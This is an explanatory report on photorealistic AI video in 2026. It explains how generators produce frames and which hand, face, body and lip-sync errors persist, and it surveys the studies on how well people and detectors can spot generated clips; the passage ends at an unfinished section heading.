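# Photorealistic AI video in 2026: which visible errors have gone, and how well people can still spot short clips

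## How is AI video made, and where do its errors come from?

Generated video is video in which an AI model has made every pixel. A user types a description or supplies a picture, and a program called a generator returns a short clip, now usually with speech and background sound. The first public generators appeared in 2023. Advertisers, makers of short drama series and ordinary social media users now use them, and some people use them to present invented events as real. An artefact is a visible or audible error caused by the way a clip was made, so the kinds of artefact depend on the method.

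### Kinds of synthetic video

People use "deepfake" for almost any convincing fake. The word comes from an older technique, the face swap, which alters camera footage. Software finds the face in each frame, replaces it with another person's or re-animates the mouth to fit new words, and blends the patch into the surrounding picture. Everything outside the patch, including the lighting and the folds of a coat, is still what the camera recorded. The patch is therefore where errors such as a soft edge along the jaw, skin that does not match the neck, or a flicker when a hand crosses the face tend to appear. Generated video has no patch, so its errors can appear anywhere in the frame, and a viewer who studies only the outline of the face may miss them.

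Newer generators blur this division because they also edit. Google's Gemini Omni Flash alters existing video on request. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), the model can change what people in a video say, but Google withheld this function at release.

There are two main kinds of AI video generation. Text-to-video works from a written description alone. Image-to-video starts from a still picture, which becomes the first frame. If that picture is a real photograph, the clip opens with a real face, setting and lighting, and the generator only has to supply what changes. This is harder when the head turns and the generator must produce a cheek or an ear that the photograph didn't show. Several generators also accept pictures, clips or recordings as reference material, which guides the result without serving as the first frame.

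### From noise to pixels

Developers of the leading commercial generators publish little about their design. In its model card, Google DeepMind describes Omni Flash as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and says it was trained on images, text, and captioned audio and video, but does not explain how the model produces its frames. Fuller accounts exist for open-weight generators, which anyone can download and run, such as Tencent's HunyuanVideo (2024) and Alibaba's Wan 2.1 (2025). OpenAI described the first Sora in similar general terms. These systems work in three steps.

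The first is compression. One frame of 1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, holds about 2.8 million numbers, and fifteen seconds at 24 frames a second hold roughly a billion. That is too many for any practical model to work on at once, so a network called an encoder learns to turn video into a much smaller set of numbers, the latent, and a second network, the decoder, learns to turn the latent back into video. In HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1, the encoder reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels across four frames from 768 numbers to 16.

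This 48-fold compression loses fine detail. A face 40 pixels wide in the back of a crowd is covered by a grid of five by five blocks, and a distant finger may be narrower than a single block. Small lettering also loses detail, though a generator has to get the spelling right too. Very quick movements come through coarsely because four frames share one set of 16 numbers.

The second step, noise removal, is where the scene takes shape. During training the developers take the latent of a real clip, x₀, and mix it with random noise, ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

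xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

The network receives this mixture, the value of t and the clip's caption. It is trained to estimate v = ε − x₀, the direction from the clip to the noise, by reducing the average squared error over millions of clips. To make a new video, the generator starts with pure noise at t = 1 and works back towards t = 0 in a few dozen small steps, subtracting a small fraction of the estimated v each time. The transformer processes all frames together and relates every small patch of the latent to every other patch, in space and in time, which is why a shirt can keep its colour from the first second to the last. Different starting noise gives a different clip for the same prompt.

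The prompt steers each step. The network usually makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without it, and the generator exaggerates the difference between them:

v = v(no prompt) + w·(v(prompt) − v(no prompt))

With w above 1, the clip follows the description more closely. If w is too high, colours become oversaturated and contrast becomes harsh, which is one source of the glossy look people associate with AI pictures. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the announcement of the generator Seedance 2.5, acknowledges an "overly artificial look" in AI video generally and lists skin, eyes, lighting and colour saturation among the things the company adjusted to reduce it.

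Sound can go through the same process. Seedance generates picture and audio together, so a footstep and its sound come from one computation. In older workflows, an editor added the sound afterwards.

In the last step, the decoder expands the latent into pixels. It fills in detail missing from the latent with plausible texture, such as pores on skin, leaves on a hedge or the grain of brick. This is usually good enough in a still frame, but in motion the texture can shimmer or crawl because the decoder may generate slightly different texture for one group of frames than for the next.

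### Motion and length

The network is trained to predict how real footage looks. The training formula has no term for mass, gravity or the number of objects in a room, so any regularity of motion the network picks up is a by-product. These by-products can be substantial. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) reports that object permanence, the fact that things go on existing while hidden, "emerged" in the first Sora simply from training with more computing power. But training averages the error over millions of clips, so rare events have little effect on what the network learns. A ball that passes through the edge of a table occupies a few patches for a few frames and adds almost nothing to the total error. Generators therefore probably do best on what cameras film constantly, such as people walking and talking, and worse on a gymnast's vault or the tying of a knot.

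Google DeepMind's model card for Omni Flash lists the ability to "simulate real-world physics" among its uses, but also lists scenes with complex motion as a remaining challenge. Both can be true of a system that imitates motion without having rules for how things move.

Longer clips are harder to generate without errors. If, as a hypothetical example, a generator had a 2% chance of a visible error in each second, independently of the others, about 10% of five-second clips and 45% of thirty-second clips would contain an error. Longer clips also take more computation, because when the transformer relates every patch to every other, doubling the number of frames quadruples the number of pairs.

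Developers have therefore long capped the length of video a generator makes in a single pass. For longer videos, they offer extension, in which the generator continues from the end of a finished clip. Nangia and Fortin (2026) introduced this function for Google's model in August, in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. Extension makes drift more likely. If a nose has changed shape slightly by the last frame of one segment, the next segment starts from the changed nose, and the generator has no way to recover the original shape unless the user supplies a reference. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references. ByteDance Seed says that characters and settings stay consistent through repeated extensions into videos of several minutes, but it supports this with chosen examples and gives no error rate.

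The public also mostly sees chosen examples, because anyone who makes a clip can discard the failures. According to *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an October 2026 column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), about eight in ten generations had been unusable a year earlier, and studios employed people just to generate the same shot repeatedly and pick a good one. The column cites a brokerage's estimate that Seedance 2.0 had a first-attempt success rate of up to about 90%, against an earlier industry average of around 20%. These figures are loose because "usable" depends on what a drama producer will accept.

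Making several clips and picking the best is cheap. Twenty attempts at a fifteen-second clip with MiniMax H3 cost about $24, at the price listed in *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' ranking of image-to-video generators. Clips in circulation therefore contain fewer artefacts than generators produce, and a patient forger can lower the number further.

### The generators, 2023 to 2026

The public systems of 2023 made a few seconds of silent video. Runway's Gen-2 began with clips of about four seconds, and Stable Video Diffusion, released that November, animated a still picture for 14 or 25 frames. Faces lost their shape and extra limbs appeared, and few viewers would have mistaken the clips for camera footage. In February 2024 OpenAI previewed Sora with silent clips of up to a minute. The company later called Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video", after the early language model that preceded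 ChatGPT.

Google's Veo 3 brought native sound, generated together with the picture, to a wide public in May 2025, in eight-second clips. OpenAI's Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025 with synchronised dialogue and sound effects, inside a social app where people could insert themselves into videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to close it, saying it needed to concentrate its staff and scarce computing power. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September for the API, through which other companies' software used the model.

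Sora may return through a deal with a startup. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* first reported the plan on 12 October 2026, and 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) described the terms. OpenAI is negotiating with a startup whose founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. The startup would adapt the model and sell it to filmmakers, and OpenAI would receive shares. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights. A column of 3 November, 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), still treats the deal as a plan. The deal would not bring back the consumer app, and for now any finding about Sora 2 concerns a generator that the public can no longer use, although its clips still circulate.

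Its competitors have made clips longer. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026, doubling the length of a clip generated in a single pass from 15 to 30 seconds. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, matched that on 15 October and allows clips to be extended to two minutes, as 杨 (2026) reported in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*. Kling's developers concentrated on fast movement and complicated camera work, which they describe as a frequent weak point of AI video.

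*Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced Google's new model on 5 November, with native clips of up to 15 seconds, up from 10, better consistency and a 30% lower price. People without a subscription can try some of the new functions in two other Google products, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026).

By mid-November, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) described native sound as a baseline expectation and 15 to 30 seconds as the standard length, with at least one open-weights model among the top three for quality. Open-weights models are harder to control at the source. OpenAI could switch Sora off, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

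### What the leaderboards measure

Claims that one generator is "the best" or "the most realistic" usually rest on an arena. In an arena, people look at two clips made from the same prompt or picture, without knowing which generator made which, and vote for the one they prefer. A formula borrowed from chess turns the votes into Elo scores. If two generators have scores A and B, the expected share of votes for the first is

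1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Only the gap between two models' scores matters. A lead of 23 points means that voters prefer the leader about 53% of the time, and a lead of 300 points means about 85%, according to *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a guide from a company that sells access to such models.

The Artificial Analysis ranking for image-to-video with sound, which includes models released up to October 2026, now has no clear winner. MiniMax H3 has 1140 points, FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5 have 1138 each, and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 has 1132. The margins of error are about 15 to 18 points either way, and those of the first seven models overlap. Kling 4.0 and Omni 1.2 Flash are not yet ranked.

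Arena, a rival site, ranks some of the same models differently. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the week of 9 to 15 November lists the older Seedance 2.0 sixth for video, one place above Seedance 2.5, and warns that the votes reflect taste rather than absolute ability.

The scores have no fixed zero either, because Artificial Analysis sets one model on each board to 1000 and scores the others relative to it. Seedance 2.0 has 1121 points on the image-to-video board, and it had 1211 in an older edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, which used a different, weaker reference model. Neither score measures how often viewers would mistake a Seedance clip for camera footage, because voters in these arenas compare generated clips only with each other and aren't asked whether either looks real. They may well favour the better-looking clip, even when a dull, badly lit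 one would more easily pass for phone footage.

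## Do hands, faces and bodies still give AI video away?

Hands, faces and bodies still sometimes give AI video away, but less reliably than in 2023. In a short clip of one person close to the camera, the better generators now tend to produce normal hands and a face that keeps its shape. Errors are more likely when people move fast or do something unusual, and probably also in crowds and among small figures in the background. Researchers have not yet counted how often the same body error appears in older and newer generators, so the only evidence of how fast generators have improved comes from examples.

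### Why hands were hard

Public advice on spotting fakes has long pointed to hands, with good reason. A hand has fourteen finger and thumb joints, and the fingers often hide one another. A photograph of someone holding a cup may show four fingers, a fist shows mostly knuckles, and two clasped hands may show ten fingers in one row. A generator learns what hands look like from pictures like these, all of them correct, but nothing in its training formula requires a hand to have five fingers. It learns that there is often another finger next to a finger. A sixth finger therefore fits well with the fingers around it, and people will notice it only if they count.

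Hands are also small. An adult's finger is about 1% as wide as the person is tall, so someone who fills the height of a 720-pixel frame has fingers about seven pixels wide. According to *ArtiFix* (Kam, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing generated video, the open generator Wan 2.1 processes video in units of 16 by 16 pixels and four frames. One unit can hold two neighbouring fingers, or all four if the person stands further back and takes up a third of the frame's height. Movement makes this worse, because a waving hand can travel its own length in four frames, which last about a sixth of a second at 24 frames a second.

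A badly drawn hand therefore adds very little to the training error, but it matters far more to viewers. *InfinityHuman* (2025), which describes a generator of talking people, notes that people are highly sensitive to hands and quickly notice a wrong number of fingers or an unnatural bend. It also says that earlier models focused on body and facial movement and neglected the hands.

Viewers are sensitive to faces too, but faces are easier to generate. They usually take up more of the frame, they appear in enormous amounts of footage, and the eyes, nose and mouth keep the same arrangement from most angles.

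### Errors in one frame and errors over time

Some body errors are visible in a paused frame. Others appear only when the clip plays, because each frame looks acceptable on its own.

| | Visible in a paused frame | Visible only in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Extra, missing or fused fingers | Fingers that merge and separate during a gesture |
| Faces | Mismatched eyes, waxy skin | Features that change after the head turns away and back |
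| Bodies | A third arm, a knee that bends sideways | Legs that swap places, two people who merge into one |
| Lettering | Letter-like shapes that spell nothing | Letters that change while the camera moves |

Two research groups have built detailed lists of artefacts and had people label clips with them. *Skyra* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) divides 23 types into "low-level forgery", such as odd colours and flickering textures, and "violation of laws", which covers breaches of physics, causality and common sense. Body errors fall under several types. "Abnormal human body structure" means extra or missing parts, such as a sixth finger, or impossible bending. "Person identity inconsistency" includes a face that disappears and comes back with different features. "Unnatural human movement" includes a walker whose legs slide sideways without ever crossing. "Shape distortion" includes warping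 objects and, in one of the paper's examples, a chef's fingers and palm blending together as he gestures.

Twenty-five trained annotators watched each generated clip next to a real clip of a similar scene. For every artefact, they recorded its type, when and where it appeared, and a written explanation. They also described the corresponding part of the real clip, which helped them avoid mistaking compression or ordinary motion blur for a generator's error. The labelled clips lasted five seconds and came from four open generators, Wan 2.1, Wan 2.2, CogVideoX 1.5 and HunyuanVideo, in versions with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

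Shape distortion made up 15.2% of the labelled artefacts, distorted text 14.1%, abnormal body structure 10.5%, unnatural human movement 6.6% and changes in a person's identity 1.1%. These are shares of all artefacts, pooled across the generators, so we cannot tell from them how many clips contained a bad hand or which generator made the most of them. The annotators removed severely distorted clips, which probably lowers the share of gross body errors, and they struggled to find a precise error in some of the best clips. The paper also prints the same percentages, to the decimal, for the artefacts that its detection software found in a different set of clips, so one of the two sets of figures may be a mistake.

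If the figures are right, faces already rarely turned into someone else's in five-second clips in 2025. This may not hold for the 30-second clips that newer generators make, because a face has more time to change.

Distorted text was still one of the most frequent errors in this sample, which is more surprising because garbled lettering is often treated as a problem of the past. Lettering is difficult for much the same reasons as hands: the strokes are thin, and their number and order have to be exactly right. The generators of 2023 mostly produced letter-like shapes. Examples from newer ones suggest that short words in large letters are now often readable.

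For *Artifact-Bench*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) watched publicly available generated clips, noted recurring failures and merged those that overlapped. This produced a longer list, with 30 types of failure in three domains. "Surface artifacts" concern colour, lens effects and texture. "Structural defects" include problems with the form and identity of people and things. "Temporal-semantic violations" concern motion, causality and continuity. Three annotators examined each generated clip independently. If they disagreed, two more reviewed it, and two experts checked everything that passed.

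The clips came partly from public sources and partly from Kling 2.1 and 2.5, Veo 3, HunyuanVideo 1.5, Wan 2.2, LTX-2.3 and daVinci-MagiHuman. Tang and colleagues do not report how often each generator made body errors, and their sample could not give a fair estimate because they wrote prompts to provoke artefacts that were scarce in public clips. That scarcity is a hint that some errors have become rare, at least in the clips people choose to publish, but the researchers do not say which ones.

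Errors can also be hard to name. Human experts who had to select every correct label from six options succeeded in about 80% of cases. This makes counts of "hand errors" or "body errors" difficult to compare across studies, as does the studies' use of different generators.

### Scores for individual generators

The closest thing to a comparison of generators is an automatic test, *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It uses separate detectors for hands, faces and bodies, trained on 150,000 frames of real and generated people. The detectors look for deformities one frame at a time, while other tests check whether a person's face and clothes stay the same throughout the clip. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) lists combined scores from March 2025 of 87.7% for the first Sora, 82.4% for HunyuanVideo and 81.6% for Wan 2.1.

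*PhyMotion* (2026) reports a separate anatomy score for several open generators, using prompts that describe human movement. The small Wan model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 0.834 out of 1. Two versions of the newer Wan 2.2 scored 0.823 (5 billion parameters) and 0.943 (14 billion). Only the larger of the two newer models beat the older one, so model size seems to matter more here than release date.

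People who compared the clips reached similar results. For body structure, their votes gave the 14-billion-parameter model an Elo score of 1600, the 5-billion-parameter model 1376 and its smaller predecessor 1429. By the formula used in video arenas, voters would prefer the 14-billion model to the 5-billion model about 78% of the time, and the 5-billion model to its predecessor only about 42% of the time.

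The anatomy score still only weakly matches what viewers notice. *PhyMotion* found a correlation of only 0.27 between the score and people's judgements of body structure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One likely reason is that the detectors examine single frames, so they miss errors visible only in motion.

### How developers reduced body errors

The companies behind the leading commercial generators have published little about what improved hands. ByteDance says only that it adjusted features such as skin and eyes in Seedance 2.5. Research papers and open generators provide more detail, but the commercial companies may have used other methods.

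One common method is reward training. After the usual training, developers score the generator's clips with a second model and adjust the generator to earn higher scores. *InfinityHuman* used 10,000 paired pictures of hands to train a scoring model to recognize realistic ones. This model scores a random frame from each clip, so hands affect the generator's training even when they cover few pixels.

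*Thinking with Frames* (2026) extends the approach to deformed faces, missing or extra limbs, and bodies that pass through objects. Its scoring model also examines frames, and training with it raised the quality of the generated video on VBench, the predecessor of VBench-2.0. Similar errors persisted in still images in May 2026, when *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* addressed impossible joints, extra limbs, and limbs that blend into clothes or furniture.

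A model that scores single frames can penalise a sixth finger, but not fingers that merge and separate again if each frame looks plausible by itself. This may explain why errors visible in a still frame declined sooner than errors of movement, though nobody seems to have tested the idea.

A less demanding method is the negative prompt, a description of what the clip should not contain. It replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so that each step also moves the clip away from that content. The standard negative prompt for Wan 2.1, reproduced by Kam and colleagues, includes "extra fingers", "fused fingers", "three legs" and "many people in the background", presumably because the model's developers had seen all of these often enough to want to avoid them.

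*PhyMotion* describes a training reward based on how a body moves. Software reconstructs a three-dimensional body from the clip, places it in a physics simulator, and scores whether the joints could move that way, whether the body is properly supported and balanced, and whether the motion is physically feasible. The researchers used this reward to train two fast versions of the small Wan model. The anatomy score rose from 0.886 to 0.951 for one version and fell from 0.876 to 0.867 for the other.

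The training also reduced movement in the clips. A standard measure of movement fell by 35% for one model and 55% for the other, and the share of clips that people found too slow rose from 3% to 8%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the people in the clips attempting less. Google's Gemini, used as a judge, did find that more clips showed the requested action in full, but still only 21.5%, compared with 13.9% before the training.

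### What has become rare, and what remains

The evidence of improvement is strongest for close-up faces. For *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) made more than 20,000 clips of people with eight open generators, including Wan 2.1, CogVideoX and LTX-2.3. They then ran software that tries to locate 68 landmarks on a face, such as the corners of the eyes. Its confidence drops if the face is misshapen or unstable. The software located all 68 landmarks with high confidence in 89% of frames with a detectable face, compared with 89% and 93% in two collections of real footage and 51% in the best of nine other collections of generated video.

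A second test scored the visual quality of the faces, which falls with blur, poor lighting and compression. The generated faces scored 0.471, while the two collections of real footage scored 0.442 and 0.601. Plenty of real footage looks worse than the generated faces, so smeared or blurry skin is no longer a dependable sign of AI video.

These results make the generators look better than they usually are. The clips lasted four to six seconds, and the researchers checked each one. If they saw a flaw, they changed the prompt or settings and generated the clip again until it passed. The other collections covered different subjects and were selected less carefully, so better technology does not fully explain the gap between 51% and 89%. But anyone trying to deceive people can select clips in the same way, and the study shows that free software can produce faces without visible flaws for someone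 willing to keep trying.

AI video can still contain visible errors when bodies move quickly or in unusual ways. In May 2026, *PhyMotion* showed clips of handstands, figure skating and floor exercises from open generators in which hands or feet floated, limbs bent implausibly or the whole pose changed abruptly. These movements are hard to generate because limbs cross and hide each other, the body turns upside down, and footage of them is much scarcer than footage of people walking. When an arm reappears from behind the body, for example, the generator has to render the correct arm in the position it should have reached.

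Commercial generators show signs of the same weakness. Kling's developers gave attention to fast movement in version 4.0, and Runway found that viewers detected clips of people more easily than other clips, which suggests that people are still hard to generate. However, none of these studies counts body errors in Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5 or Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, so it is unclear how often the best current generators get bodies wrong in movements such as cartwheels.

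The main reason to expect errors in crowds and small background figures is that compression loses fine detail. Li and colleagues describe a typical case of merging in which three moving people become two, and the negative prompt for Wan 2.1 suggests that its developers had trouble with busy backgrounds. But the studies do not report errors by the size of the figure. Errors in background figures may be common and still go unnoticed, since most viewers watch the person in front.

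### Repairing a bad hand

Fixing a body error in a clip used to mean generating the whole clip again. In November 2026, Kam and colleagues presented ArtiFix, software that can repair just the affected part. It needs neither the original prompt nor the original generator. A small network finds the region to redraw, including the whole affected object or body part. A second network, based on Wan 2.1, fills in the region using the surrounding video and a cut-out picture of the original object. Pixels outside the region don't change. This is practical because artefacts tend to be small. In the flawed clips the researchers used, the marked area typically covered about 4% of the frame.

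The body errors in their examples are familiar. In a clip from CogVideoX-5B, a juggler has a malformed hand and a ball turns into part of his face. In one from CogVideoX-2B, a climber merges with the wall. The researchers also generated 520 clips with both CogVideoX models and with Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2, using prompts they expected to cause artefacts. They give no breakdown by body part or generator, so the examples show that such errors still occur in open generators but not how often.

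Eleven people rated repairs of ten clips on a scale from 1 to 5. ArtiFix scored 3.63 for removing the artefact and 4.36 for preserving the rest of the video. Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, given a text prompt to fix the most noticeable artefacts, scored 2.95 and 3.40. The difference in removal was not statistically significant with so few clips.

In a blind test, six other people compared repaired versions of new clips with the originals. They judged the ArtiFix version better in 48 of 60 trials and the Gemini Omni version better in 27 of 60, which is no better than chance. An AI judge rated only 49 of 103 ArtiFix repairs as cleaner than the originals, but its ratings agreed only moderately with those of human viewers.

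ArtiFix takes about 84 seconds to repair a 49-frame section on a single data-centre graphics processor. Fast, complex motion is still difficult for it, as it is for video generators, because the network that redraws the region has much the same weaknesses as they do.

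## Do lips and voices still fall out of step?

In some AI videos, the speech still does not match the speaker's lips. This is more common when several people talk or the background is noisy than when one person speaks clearly to the camera. A fake voice can match the lips perfectly, so good synchronisation does not show that a clip is real.

### Two ways to make a person speak

One way is to re-animate the mouth in existing footage to fit a new soundtrack. Researchers call the result a lip-sync deepfake, as distinct from a face swap, which replaces the whole face. Tools such as Wav2Lip cover the lower face and draw a new mouth to fit the sound, but keep the original head position, as *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) explains. The result can have the soft or flickering edges typical of any patch, and head movements that match the original words instead of the new ones. People tend to nod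 or lift the chin when they stress a word, so a re-animated speaker may stress one word with the voice and another with the head. Few viewers are likely to notice this, but software can look for it.

The other way is to generate the whole person together with the voice. Developers used to do this in two stages, making a silent video first and adding sound with a separate model. According to *AVBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a test of video generators that produce sound, the sound and picture often fell out of step because the sound model had no access to the process that had created the movement. This was a particular problem for speech, because the lip movements were fixed before there were any words to match.

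Generators with native sound make the picture and sound at the same time. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) describes a common design with two linked networks, one for each, which exchange information as they remove noise. Because neither the picture nor the sound has to follow a finished version of the other, the head, face and voice can agree better than in re-animated footage. However, the generator may invent words or move the wrong person's lips, and the voice may not suit the room.

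### How much delay do people notice?

*Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998), a recommendation from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, gives limits for how far sound and picture can drift apart before viewers notice. It draws on tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia, and ITU lists it as in force. On average, viewers noticed sound that came about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. They accepted errors of up to about 90 milliseconds early or 185 milliseconds late.

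At 24 frames a second, one frame lasts 1000/24, or about 42 milliseconds. The thresholds then work out as follows.

| Error | Sound early | Sound late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (42 ms) | Just below the noticeable level | Not noticeable |
| 2 frames (83 ms) | Noticeable but acceptable | Not noticeable |
| 3 frames (125 ms) | Unacceptable | Just noticeable |
| 4 frames (167 ms) | Unacceptable | Noticeable but acceptable |
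| 5 frames (208 ms) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

People may tolerate late sound better than early sound because they are used to it. Sound takes about 125 milliseconds to travel 43 metres, so we see a distant hammer strike before we hear it.

These are averages for television, and ITU's test conditions call for a newsreader whose lips are easy to see. Viewers of a small face on a phone may miss larger errors. A constant delay is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary digital equipment and careless editing cause it too. Timing that changes during a sentence is more suspicious, as are mouth shapes that don't match the sounds even though the timing is right.

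### Closed lips for p, b and m

Every speech sound, or phoneme, needs a certain mouth position, and the visible mouth shape is called a viseme. Several phonemes can share a viseme, which is why "pat", "bat" and "mat" look alike to a lip-reader. The sounds p, b and m are useful for checking videos because a speaker has to close the lips completely to make them, whatever the volume or emphasis. For f and v, the speaker only brings the lower lip to the upper teeth.

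In *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2020) developed a forensic test that checks whether a speaker's lips close for p, b and m. They transcribed the speech, found the start of each of these sounds, and examined six frames around it. They counted a sound as correct if the lips closed in at least one frame. In real videos, the lips closed for 99.7% of 1,582 sounds. In three sets of videos re-animated with research software, they closed for 77%, 70% and 19%.

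Four fakes from Instagram and YouTube did much better, but only after the researchers shifted the soundtrack to its best position, which raised the figure from 46% to 91%. Anyone checking a clip by eye should therefore first see whether the whole soundtrack is early or late.

This test is less useful for short clips because they contain few of the sounds it checks. People in the real videos made about 0.7 of these sounds a second, or roughly six in eight seconds of continuous speech. If a fake gets each one right 91% of the time, independently of the others, about 58% of eight-second clips and 13% of 30-second clips will contain no errors. Agarwal and colleagues also found that their method improved steadily with clip length. With manual checks of 30-second clips, it caught more than 97% of the fakes in two of the sets and wrongly flagged 4% of real videos.

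*PIA* (2025) still found lip-sync fakes in which the lips failed to close for p, b and m, or took the wrong shape for f, v and o. Closures may be missing because they can last only two or three frames, and generators such as Wan 2.1 compress four frames together.

Newer software compares sound and lips without a transcript. Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, trained a detector on two-second clips. Some of the fakes had only a new soundtrack, and in others Wav2Lip had also redrawn the mouth to match. The detector averaged 95.8% accuracy across the different kinds of clip. A version given the whole face instead of just the mouth did far worse, probably because head movements and expressions obscured the small differences that mattered.

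The detector's accuracy fell to 82.8% on fakes from Video-Retalking, a tool it had not seen in training. Both tools date from 2022 or earlier. The results show that fixing the overall timing doesn't remove every mismatch, but they don't show that clips from Veo or Seedance have the same mismatches. None of these studies counts missed lip closures in clips from current generators that produce sound along with the video.

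### How well do recent generators synchronise speech?

Yang and colleagues measured lip sync in five generators with SyncNet, a network that estimates how well mouth movements match speech. Higher scores are better, but no particular score marks the point where viewers would notice a problem. With one or two speakers in quiet surroundings, Kling 2.6 scored 8.1, Veo 3 Fast 6.6, Seedance 1.5 Pro 5.0, Sora 2 4.9 and Wan 2.6 4.5.

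The researchers then used harder prompts, with three or four speakers, fast or overlapping speech, noise, partly hidden faces and sudden changes of emotion. Every generator's score fell. Kling's halved to 4.0, and the other four scored between 3.0 and 3.8. Some of the drop may come from the measurement, since SyncNet must also match each voice to a face.

ByteDance instead had industry experts rate how well sound matched picture, on a scale from 1 to 5, for *Seedance 2.0* (2026), its technical report on the predecessor of Seedance 2.5. The ratings covered sound effects as well as speech. For text-to-video, the averages were 3.75 for Seedance 2.0, 2.91 for Seedance 1.5, 2.78 for Kling 3.0, 2.67 for Kling 2.6, 2.65 for Sora 2 Pro and 2.54 for Veo 3.1. Judges gave at least a 3 to 93% of the Seedance 2.0 clips, compared with 54% to 70% for the other models.

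The company was testing its own product, and independent researchers have not repeated the comparison. Its judges also preferred Seedance 1.5 to Kling 2.6, whereas Kling scored much better on SyncNet. The two tests used different prompts and did not measure quite the same thing, so they give no reliable ranking. The gain from Seedance 1.5 to 2.0 is large enough that some of it is probably real.

### Footsteps, doors and other sounds

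Sound effects also have timing errors, such as a glass that is heard breaking before it hits the floor. *Beyond Time Shifts* (2026) tested six generators with 185 prompts about physical events. Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 performed best, and the open model LTX-2 did worse.

Even the best two generators, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, had trouble with sound in unusual scenes. *BRITE* (2026) asked generators to show implausible events and scored the choice of sound and its timing separately, each out of 1. Sora 2 got 0.76 for choice and 0.55 for timing, and Veo 3.1 got 0.69 and 0.63. It describes the audio as "a loose layer on top of the visuals". Ordinary sounds, such as footsteps or closing doors, may well turn out better.

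Small differences in automatic synchronization scores mean little. Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *What Do Audio-Visual Synchronization Metrics Actually Measure?*, applied four common measures to the same 75 real clips. Agreement between the measures was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.71 among human raters in an earlier study. One measure, Synchformer, was good at detecting delays the researchers had added but handled shuffled pieces of sound poorly.

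### When the voice is fake but the lips fit

A forger can change a speaker's voice without disturbing the lip sync by using voice conversion software, which makes one person's speech sound like another's while keeping the words and their timing. The lips still close on every p, b and m, so checking them doesn't reveal the change.

Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem in *MOZAIC*. They took real clips of people talking and released each in four versions: picture and voice both real, only the picture fake, only the voice fake, and both fake. The fake pictures came from the face-swap program FaceFusion and two versions of Wan 2.2, and the fake voices from the voice converter Seed-VC. They also passed the real voices through sound-synthesis software, so that detectors could not identify the fake ones just by the traces such software leaves. The collection has 137,745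 clips, each three or six seconds long.

Researchers asked twelve AI models that accept both video and sound which part of each clip was fake. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It recognised 43.6% of the clips in which only the picture was fake, but just 7.5% of those in which only the voice was fake. When the researchers removed the sound for five models, three became slightly more accurate, which suggests that these models made little use of the sound.

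Detectors trained for the task did much better. The best reached 98.4%, but only 78.3% when the researchers left FaceFusion's clips out of its training and then tested it on them, apparently because it had learned to recognize traces of particular programs. Raza and colleagues had discarded fakes with poor lip sync or unstable pictures, so the remaining clips were harder to detect than the programs' average output.

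*HumanForge* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a collection of 18,849 fakes. Of these, 2,721 were made with InfiniteTalk, SkyReels and Wan and show people whose speech is driven by a soundtrack. A simple detector that examines frames was right only 58% to 59% of the time on these clips, where guessing gives about 50%. General-purpose vision-language models with no special training scored 42% to 56%.

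Two stronger detectors designed for still images were right about 99% of the time on the same clips, so single frames did contain usable traces. This casts doubt on Xu and colleagues' suggestion that single frames contain too little evidence because the errors lie in subtle timing. But when the researchers trained detectors only on InfiniteTalk clips and tested them on the collection's other generators, the best averaged only 65%. AI models wrote all the explanations of what is wrong with each fake, so those explanations are not a sound basis for counting lip-sync errors.

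Deepfake detectors can also mistake a real person listening with a still mouth for a fake. Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026), in *When Stillness Looks Fake*, ran 16 detectors on real conversations. In a set of YouTube conversations, all 16 tended to rate the same real person as more suspicious when silent than when speaking. After the researchers adjusted the detectors to this set, the typical detector wrongly flagged 7.4% of silent stretches and 2.8% of speaking ones.

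### Where errors remain

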